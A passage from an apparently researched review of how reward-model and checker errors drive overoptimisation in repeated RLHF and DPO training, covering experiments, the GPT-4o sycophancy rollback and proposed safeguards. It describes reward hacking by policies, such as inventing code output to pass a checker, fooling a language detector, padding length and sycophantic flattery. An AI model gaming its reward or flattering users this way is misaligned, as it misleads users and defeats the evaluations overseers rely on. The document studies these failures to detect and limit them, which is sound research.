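Whether an error accumulates depends on whether the policy can learn to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in checkers that mark answers right or wrong. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or on other features of the answer, such as a particular word.

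Random errors shrink the training signal without redirecting it. Suppose that a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. On average, a right answer earns 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

In the formula for t rounds, this replaces exp(t × r/β) with exp(t × J × r/β), which has the same effect as a stronger penalty. The policy still moves in the right direction as long as J is positive.

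Large models can tolerate a lot of such noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics while the checker gave reversed marks on 40% of questions. Its accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct marks. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the marks were reversed on 30% of questions.

Preference loops may be more sensitive. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, using each round's policy as the reference model for the next. With clean labels from a gold reward model, the win rates against the starting model were 58.2%, 62.0% and 63.9% in successive rounds. When they flipped 10% of the labels at random, the win rates were 56.8%, 61.5% and 59.7%. They attribute the drop to errors that pass from one round to the next through the reference model. But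 they tested only one small model and did not repeat the runs with a fixed reference, so the cause is uncertain.

A frozen reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same answer, so its errors are not random in that sense. They matter most if they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding faults to an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed learning. One model learned to reply in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector.

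Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code and make up the code's output instead of doing the sum.

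The two words had different effects because they appeared alongside different behaviour. Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if those answers were worse and to a plateau if they were better. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear.

That last result differs from the three-answer example, where the rare, bad answer wins, because these checkers give only 0 or 1, so a wrongly accepted answer never scores higher than a correct one. A reward model's scores have no such ceiling, and C scores higher than A.

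The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range to cover only one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start of training, but the final result was worse, probably because the errors pushed every answer in the same direction.

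### Picking the best answer also picks errors

Training on the highest-scoring of several answers, as Dong and colleagues did, selects for large errors in an answer's favour as well as for high quality. Suppose that true quality and error are independent across a policy's answers, and that each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of eight answers has a proxy reward about 2.0 above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average about 1.0 of that is true quality and 1.0 is error.

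The share of the proxy gain that is real depends on how much the errors vary compared with quality. If errors varied twice as much as quality, the proxy gain would be 3.2 but the true gain would be 0.64.

The resulting labels can still be accurate. Under the original assumptions, the reward model ranks a random pair of answers correctly 75% of the time. It ranks the best and worst of eight correctly about 96% of the time, because their scores are usually far apart. But its errors often share a cause, such as a preference for longer answers. The chosen answers then tend to be longer than the rejected ones, DPO trains the model to write longer answers, and the next round starts from those.

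The problem is worse on prompts that the policy rarely answers well. For example, if a checker accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones, about 5% of the answers it accepts are bad when half of the policy's answers are good. That share rises to about 49% when only one answer in 20 is good.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted an answer, and asked human experts to review a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% to be false positives when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. A language-model judge found only about half as many. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results, sampling 16 answers per problem instead of two produced three times as many training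 pairs but a slightly lower average score (20.7 against 21.7).

### Rare but enormous errors

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, each further round adds equal amounts of quality and error, so the scores become inflated but the policy keeps improving. Quality can stall or decline only if the errors have a different distribution or are related to quality.

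In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so very large ones are almost impossible. With heavy tails, a few answers have enormous errors, and a policy can get a high average reward even if it gives those answers very rarely.

If a reward model overrates one answer in a billion by more than 1,000 points, a policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it overrates one answer in 10¹⁵ by more than 100,000 points, a policy that gives those answers 0.01% of the time also gains at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of 0.0024. In both cases, at least 99% of the policy's answers are as good or bad as before, so true quality hardly changes. If errors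 were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points from error alone would require a KL divergence of 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true quality. No KL penalty, however strong, can rule out such policies. The theorem doesn't show that training will find them. The problem also doesn't arise if the reward has an upper limit.

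The reward models they tested don't seem to have such errors. When they scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. They also searched for nonsense text with very high scores. Producing the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they tested only two fairly small reward models, and no search can cover every possible text.

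If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors are related to quality, with the largest errors tending to occur on bad answers. This happens in the three-answer example, and it may also happen when a model judges its own answers, if its errors depend on its confidence.

A reward model's errors can cause problems even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on middling ones. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. As the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average of all answers.

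### Errors that do little harm or even help

Some errors have almost no effect, and some speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which is which by studying how policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, moves probability between answers. In their simplest case, an answer gains ground at a rate equal to its current probability times the gap between its score and the policy's average score. This leads to four main cases:

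| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to give it |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: learning can stall there |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the answer is actually the best one |
| A common middling answer gets a low score | Can help the policy reach the best answer sooner |

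In the last and most surprising case, a reward model's error helps training. Suppose that the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a middling answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training pushes the middling answer up about 26 times as fast as the best one, because the policy gives it more often. The policy can then settle on the middling answer for a very long time, and Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gives the middling answer a low score avoids the delay.

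Underrating B has a similar effect in the three-answer example. If the reward model scored B at −1 instead of 0, the true reward after round 1 would be 0.65 instead of 0.47. By round 5 it would be 0.13 either way, because B has almost disappeared and the error on C determines the outcome.

Errors on answers that are rare enough at the start also barely affect training up to a given time, as Shang and colleagues prove. However, the highest starting probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a single short run may matter after many rounds.

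The proofs cover a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. To test the idea outside these conditions, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually better predicted which reward model would produce the best policy. But its correlation with the final result stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a weak basis for choosing a reward model before training.

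## What evidence is there that policies drift or exploit the reward model?

In the three-answer example, the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The clearest evidence that this also happens with language models comes from experiments with a gold reward model.

### How gold reward changes as the policy moves away

Gao and colleagues drew the first detailed curves in 2022. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against proxy reward models of many sizes. They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of n answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold reward counts as zero, the results fit two formulas:

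Best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Of the two fitted constants, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends downwards. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

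Setting the slope of the reinforcement-learning formula to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). Relative to that peak, the curve has the same shape for every α and β:

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. A developer who stops at a quarter of the best KL divergence gives up only 15% of the gain. Going to twice the best KL divergence loses 8%, which the developer may not notice, but the loss keeps growing beyond that point.

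The size of the reward model mattered more than the size of the policy. As the reward model grew, α hardly changed in the reinforcement-learning runs but β fell steadily, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model. This finding rests on two policies from 2022 and may not hold for current models. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might stop holding once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

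Gao and colleagues did most of these runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for the square root. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed across answers with standard deviation σ, and no policy at a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K) over the starting model. A gain of two standard deviations needs a KL divergence of at least 2, and a gain of four needs at least 8. This limit applies even if the reward model is perfect, so slowing gains alone are not evidence of exploitation. The clearest evidence is the downturn in gold reward.

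Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. But these curves, like Gao's, show what happens as optimisation gets heavier within a run, not over repeated rounds.

### When the learned reward model and the gold model disagree

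Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, used the same design at Nvidia with much larger models, including a gold model with 340 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each of 120,000 chat prompts from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and scored them with the gold model. For each prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random other answer as rejected.

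They then compared three ways of training. The first was DPO on these pairs. The other two were online, meaning the policy wrote new answers at every step. These two differed only in whether the scores came from a reward model trained on the same pairs or from the gold model. In each case, the gold model compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 1,024 new prompts.

| Training | Win rate, 8-billion-parameter policy (%) | Win rate, 70-billion-parameter policy (%) |
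|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labelled pairs | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Online, scored by the learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| Online, scored by the gold model | 78.6 | 85.7 |

Policies trained on the learned reward model's scores barely improved on the starting model, whose win rate would be 50%. As training went on, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the gold scores fell.

The table makes the learned reward model look better than it would in practice. Sun and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest gold score on a separate set of prompts, so the figures come from near the top of each curve. In a closed loop, there is no gold score to choose by, and a developer who trusted the learned reward model would have kept training and ended up with a worse policy.

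Xiong and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both found that training on labels from a learned reward model beat DPO on the original comparisons, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments the learned reward model did far worse than DPO. They didn't investigate why, but they conclude that their standard way of training the reward model is probably not enough and leave better methods to later work. Whether a frozen reward model helps seems to depend on details of how it was made.

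### Why three improving rounds are weaker evidence

In the same study, Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of training, using each round's policy as the reference model for the next. The 70-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 85.7% to 88.3% and then 90.1%. On a second set of prompts, it rose from 85.5% to 93.8%. Three rounds of ordinary DPO with the 8-billion-parameter model also brought steady gains, from 68.0% to 83.0%.

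In these runs, the gold model supplied the training signal and also judged the results, so the rise in win rate doesn't show that closed loops prevent exploitation. A policy that learned to exploit a quirk of the gold model would also have won more often. In theory, the same rise would occur with any reward model, good or bad. Sun and colleagues also used the gold model to choose checkpoints and training settings.

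The three rounds show that repeated optimisation with a moving reference can keep raising the optimised score without destabilising training. The same runs would have been evidence about drift if people, or even a different strong reward model, had compared the three policies.

Sun and colleagues argue that training in rounds makes exploitation less likely than weakening the KL penalty does, since each new reference model is more "quality-controlled". This seems to conflict with the result that t rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to one round with the penalty divided by t. Both can hold if someone checks the policy between rounds and discards bad checkpoints, since the equivalence assumes no such selection. But in these experiments the gold model did the checking, and the argument is much weaker without it or people in its place.

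### Four rounds measured against an answer key

In mathematics, the quality of answers can be measured without a reward model. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, ran four rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 2-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model first learned to imitate example solutions written by the smaller one. A second copy of the small model, fine-tuned to pick the better of two answers, then labelled the larger model's answers in every round. This labeller stayed the same throughout, and no person labelled anything new.

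| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| cDPO, which allows for random label errors | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Under DPO, accuracy fell in every round. The total drop of 1.8 points is small, and the first round had brought little if any improvement over the starting model. The decline still deserves attention because it was steady and because correct answers define the score.

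Bad labels were the main cause. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small model with an oracle that always picked the better answer, DPO improved the policy, and a weak KL penalty worked best. With the small model's labels, a weak penalty led to overoptimisation. A strong penalty prevented that but kept the policy close to a starting model that had learned many of its supervisor's mistakes.

cDPO slowed the decline without producing a gain. Another variant designed for random label errors, rDPO, ended at 33.9%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues point out that their labeller's errors are systematic, so methods that assume random ones offer little protection. This fits the experiments with faulty checkers, where errors that followed a pattern did much more damage than random ones.

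The last row of the table shows that the labels still contained useful information. In iterative label refinement, the same small model selects which example solutions to replace with ones written by the larger model, and at most 15% change per round. A new model is then trained from scratch on the revised examples. Accuracy rose for three rounds before slipping. Ye and colleagues think training from scratch helps because each new model can learn from better data without carrying over the previous model's errors.

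The set-up was probably harsher than normal practice. The labeller was smaller than the policy and had learned to tell reference solutions from the attempts of a partly trained small model. In the loop, it instead had to compare two answers from a larger model. Ye and colleagues reduced the effect by training only on the 15% of labels the small model was most confident about. When they used all the labels, accuracy after one round was 32% instead of 36%. Training against a static reward model also collapsed in *Cooper* (2025), again on problems with an answer key. But the size of the decline in one small, deliberately weak set-up doesn't tell us what a good reward model would do.

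### Length

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit, partly because it's easy to count. Dong and colleagues measured length bias in both of the reward models they used by sampling several answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the starting policy and calculating the correlation between length and score within each prompt. The 
average was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own reward model. They think their model was less biased partly because some of its extra training data contained preferred answers that were shorter than the rejected ones.

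The recipe magnifies the small correlation of 0.06 between score and length by pairing the best of eight answers with the worst. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of eight differ in score by about 2.8 standard deviations. The chosen answer is then longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.06 × 2.8, or about 0.17 standard deviations of length. With UltraRM-13B, the difference is 0.54 standard deviations. The average difference favors longer answers across tens of thousands of pairs, and each round starts from the longer answers that the previous round produced.

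Dong and colleagues found that their trained policy wrote much longer answers than the starting model. The policy trained with UltraRM-13B wrote answers about 14% longer still. Answers also grew longer from round to round when researchers at Meta had a model rate its own answers.

To test a remedy, Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points from the score for every character, so that 1,000 extra characters cost an answer one point. They then repeated the three rounds. The resulting answers were 42% shorter, and the benchmarks disagreed about whether they were better:

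| Benchmark | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 31.3 | 38.1 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 29.1 | 22.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| HumanEval, coding (%) | 64.6 | 66.5 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 65.3 | 65.5 |

Scores on the two chat benchmarks moved about seven points in opposite directions. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but the version of Arena-Hard used here did not. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours long answers. The wordy policy trained with UltraRM-13B supports this: it scored 24.3 on Arena-Hard, ahead of the concise policy, but did worse on AlpacaEval 2 and most of the academic tests. Alternatively, Arena-Hard's difficult questions may need longer answers. Either way, some of the Arena-Hard gain from the original three rounds may have come from length.

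Removing the length bias doesn't remove overoptimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and the correction may even have made the fall worse. This suggests that the policy was exploiting more than length. Rafailov and colleagues also found that less capable models relied more on simple features such as length.

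### Formatting, confident tone and flattery

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys what else policies exploit. It attributes the pattern to compression. A reward model has to reduce many qualities, such as accuracy, relevance and tone, to one number. The number best preserves features that are easy to detect and that raters usually liked, such as headings, lists and an authoritative tone. A policy can therefore raise its score more easily by adding these features than by giving a better answer.

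The evidence is stronger for length than for formatting and tone. On length, Wang and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues, who found that answers grew steadily longer over training and that length accounted for a large share of the measured improvement. They also cite a study in which reward models that score each step of a solution gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. For formatting and tone, they offer an explanation of why reward models would pick up the bias but no comparable measurements.

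Confident tone is the more worrying of the two, since it can hide mistakes. A scorer that sees only the text of an answer can give a fluent explanation that the model made up the same score as a sound one, and a higher score than an honest admission of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models' written reasoning didn't match how they had reached their answers. Those experiments show that the problem exists, but showing that preference training caused it would require comparing the same model before and after training.

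Sycophancy means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy. A reward model can learn to favor it from the original comparisons, because people tend to prefer answers that support their views. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which twelve models each chose between an accurate reply and an agreeable one. The larger models were more sycophantic, perhaps because they are better at working out what a user believes. Because the test compared finished models, it can't separate the effect of the reward model from other differences between them.

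A more capable reward model is not necessarily harder to exploit. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better than ordinary ones on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

### Chat benchmarks can reward the same faults

Most claims that a closed loop works rest on benchmarks judged by a language model, so biases that the judge shares with the reward model can make exploitation look like progress. Dong and colleagues found a likely case when they trained a variant for more passes from certain starting checkpoints. It scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.3 and 29.1 for the model they released, but its scores on academic tests dropped significantly, by an amount they don't report.

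They chose to present the lower-scoring model after people reviewed its answers to some randomly chosen prompts. They also warn that small models can overfit a benchmark's limited set of questions, which makes a high score weak evidence of real ability. Without the academic tests and the human check, releasing the higher-scoring variant would have been the natural decision.

The judge's settings also affect the score. The released model scored 31.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.2 under another configuration of the benchmark, which Dong and colleagues say agrees better with human evaluation. This six-point difference is two-thirds of the gap between their three rounds of training and DPO on fixed data.

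Some benchmarks miss real changes. Sun and colleagues tracked MT-Bench during a run and found that its score only fluctuated while their gold score clearly rose. A flat score on a chat benchmark is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and a gain is fairly weak evidence that people would prefer the new policy. Academic tests with answer keys are useful for detecting damage, but a model can keep its mathematical ability while becoming long-winded or sycophantic.

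### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users found it too agreeable. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

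OpenAI had made several changes at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so giving those ratings more weight would push the model toward such answers.

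Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is strong evidence that training on a misleading reward can change a widely used model in ways its developer didn't intend and didn't catch. It is weak evidence about closed loops, because the added signal came from people in large quantities, so the problem was what their ratings measured. A quick thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at that moment, which may differ from whether the answer was true or good for them. OpenAI also explained the change only after the fact. It had changed several things together and hasn't published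 an experiment that separates their effects.

The evidence is indirect for a loop without people. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings that favor agreement would learn that preference and apply it in every round. Testing the resulting policy on another sample of those ratings would not reveal the problem.

### What people have checked directly

The most direct evidence from human raters is still the 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which ratings rose and then fell as optimisation against a reward model increased. But the study covered one task, used models that are very weak by current standards, and did not run several rounds.

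Ye and colleagues came closer to a multi-round test with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each, and the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on those answers. In each of two rounds of DPO, workers compared 1,000 pairs of the model's answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. The model improved quickly and then levelled off with a weak KL penalty, and improved slowly with a strong one.

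The pattern was closer to that of the mathematics experiments with reliable labels than to that of the experiments with the small model's labels. Even hurried people seem to have been decent judges of these answers. However, people supplied fresh labels for the training loop, and GPT-4o graded the results, so there is no human judgment of whether the second round's model was better than the first's.

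The designs therefore support different claims, and the evidence is much better for heavy optimisation in general than for repeated rounds without people:

| Design | Heavy optimisation eventually lowers quality | Quality falls over closed-loop rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated gold reward | Strong: similar curves across model sizes and training methods | Weak: in Sun and colleagues' three rounds, the labeller was also the judge |
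| Answer key | Strong for faulty checkers, on tasks that have a key | Moderate: one steady four-round decline, with a weak labeller |
| Benchmark judge | Moderate: the verdict depends on the judge and its settings | Weak: scores usually rise, but the judge may share the reward model's biases |
| Human raters | Moderate: a direct result, but on one task with old models | None in these studies |
| Deployment | Moderate: one serious incident with several possible causes | None: GPT-4o's added signal came from users |

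The most important gap is the lack of results from human raters. To fill it, researchers would need to train a policy for several rounds on a frozen reward model and have people compare each round's answers with those from earlier rounds. Aouad and colleagues' September 2026 study included neither the repeated training nor the human comparisons.

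## Which safeguards work without new human labels?

A developer who can't collect new human labels can correct the reward model with other information, or limit how far the policy can exploit it. The main tests of both approaches judged the results with a gold model, a language model or an answer key, not with people.

### Reweighting the old labels

A reward model's errors matter most on the answers that the current policy writes, but its training data came from an earlier policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model at intervals on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the policy's current output. The weight of a comparison is

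w = (π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)) / (π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected))

Training multiplies each comparison's loss by w. If the chosen answer has become four times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, w is 2 and the comparison counts double. The label stays valid because a person's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

Real reward models can't fit every kind of answer equally well, so they tend to fit best where their training data is concentrated. Reweighting the data shifts that better fit to the answers the policy produces now. A reward model that could represent people's preferences perfectly, and had unlimited data, wouldn't need this correction.

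However, a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each comparison. Four comparisons with weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have an effective sample size of 10²/65.5, or about 1.5. The loss is far greater for a language model. If the logarithms of the probability ratios are normally distributed, the effective share of the data is exp(−4 × KL). The study's 278,496 comparisons would then be equivalent to about 5,100 at a KL divergence of 1 and fewer than two at a KL divergence of 3, and its policies moved well beyond 3.

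The researchers therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A raw weight of e^−100, which would erase a comparison, becomes 0.90. They also capped the raw weights at about 10, so no final weight exceeds 1.003. This preserves nearly all of the effective sample size but barely reweights the old labels.

The method still did well. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

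| Task and policy | Frozen reward model (%) | Reward model retrained twice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. Another run on that task used four retrainings and reached 74.9%, though the last retraining added little.

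Much of the improvement probably comes from resetting the reference model at each stage, not from the weights. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training scored 59.6%, resetting the reference while keeping the old reward model scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. The reset therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Some of the rest may come from retraining the reward model, since a model trained again on the same labels can make slightly different mistakes. The researchers didn't test retraining with equal weights, which would have separated the effect of retraining from that of the weights.

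Reweighting also can't make up for answers that are missing from the labelled data. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the weights are always defined, but a finite dataset can miss rare answers. If the starting model uses some trick once in a million answers, there is a 57% chance that the study's 556,992 labelled answers contain no example of it. Overoptimised policies produce answers that the starting model rarely would, such as the summaries containing "stubbornly postponees". Reweighting also requires the probability of every labelled answer under the model that wrote it, which developers rarely have for pooled public data.

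### Assuming that the newer answer is better

A reward model needs labels on new answers to learn about them. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, generate these labels from the training process. They first improve the policy with DPO, using labels from the current reward model. Then they pair the policy's answers to the same prompts from before and after the update, label the updated policy's answer as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs.

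In theory, this adds nothing. Suppose that DPO reaches its exact solution, so that an update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Given one answer from the old policy and one from the new, the probability that answer y is the newer one and answer z the older is

P(y is newer) = σ((r(y) − r(z)) / β)

With β = 1, this is the same as the old reward model's preference. In the three-answer example, the reward model wrongly scores C half a point above A. C would win 62% of the new comparisons between the two, so retraining would preserve the error. With a smaller β, retraining would increase it.

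Any benefit must therefore come from differences between real training and this ideal. For example, the policy may generalise from the labels better than the reward model does. There do seem to be benefits. Shi and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and the reward model that Dong and colleagues had used. After two policy updates, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with the frozen reward model.

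Updating the reward model cannot explain all of that lead, because Mutual-Taught was already ahead by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first policy update, before the reward model had changed. A cleaner test used the reward models to train a different policy, Mistral 7B, which scored 42.0% with the original reward model and 46.8% with the final one. On RewardBench, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while its accuracy in the chat and safety categories changed by at most 1.2 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the policy's newer answers on reasoning were more reliable training examples because the policy was already strong in that area.

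They also ran four shorter rounds, which test the assumption directly:

| Round | Reward model prefers the new policy's answer (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5 | 34.7 |
| 2 | 67.3 | 41.0 |
| 3 | 65.1 | 44.9 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 40.3 |

In round 4, the assumption failed. The policy got worse according to GPT-4, yet the reward model still scored the newer answers higher more than half the time. Pairs from this round would have trained the reward model to favor answers from the worse policy.

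Shi and colleagues use two defences. They stop training when the reward model prefers the new policy on fewer than 60% of prompts, which would have caught round 4. But this is one run with a margin of 2.3 points, and a policy that found a strong exploit could stay well above 60%. They also discard pairs in which the old reward model scores the newer answer much lower. This removes some bad labels but not exploits, because the old reward model scores exploits too high.

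Other ways of generating labels have had mixed results. The off-policy study also tested a method that samples ten answers per prompt and labels an answer from the largest agreeing group as the better one. Retraining the reward model on these labels beat a frozen reward model in only one of four comparisons. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and reward model that adapt to each other may come to rely on the same shortcuts. They cite URPO, a system in which self-generated rewards alone often failed to produce a reliable evaluator and human preference data was still necessary.

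### Updating on answers that a program can check

Mathematics offers information from outside the policy and the reward model. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used it to keep a reward model up to date while training two small language models. The reward model takes the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

When the reward model was frozen, training with Qwen2.5 1.5B collapsed around step 120. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 58% to below 52%, while the reward jumped to nearly 1.0. In the final results, accuracy was 29.7%.

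Cooper updates the reward model at every training step. For each problem, Cooper picks one of the policy's solutions that a rule-based checker accepts. A language model then rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learns to score the original higher than the rewrite. With these updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.1%.

The correct answers serve as an outside reference. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions that the checker accepted were correct. It missed 204 other correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse their format. These misses do little harm because Cooper needs only one accepted solution from the 16 it samples for each problem. If the checker accepts none, Cooper skips the update.

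Average accuracy would not have shown which reward model was safe to train against. The frozen model scored 89.4% on a separate benchmark of solutions and the updated one stayed near 89.7%, but only training against the frozen model led to a collapse.

Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the reward model prevents exploitation, but their experiment shows this only for updates on correct answers. They didn't test updates without correct answers, and the analysis of Mutual-Taught suggests that such updates can preserve errors. Hong and colleagues also argue that training settings don't explain the collapse, but they used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and report no runs with a stronger one.

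Cooper's practical advantage is also small where an answer key exists. Training directly on the checker's verdicts averaged 57.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for Cooper. With Llama 3.2 1B, direct training averaged 42.2% and Cooper averaged 42.7%.

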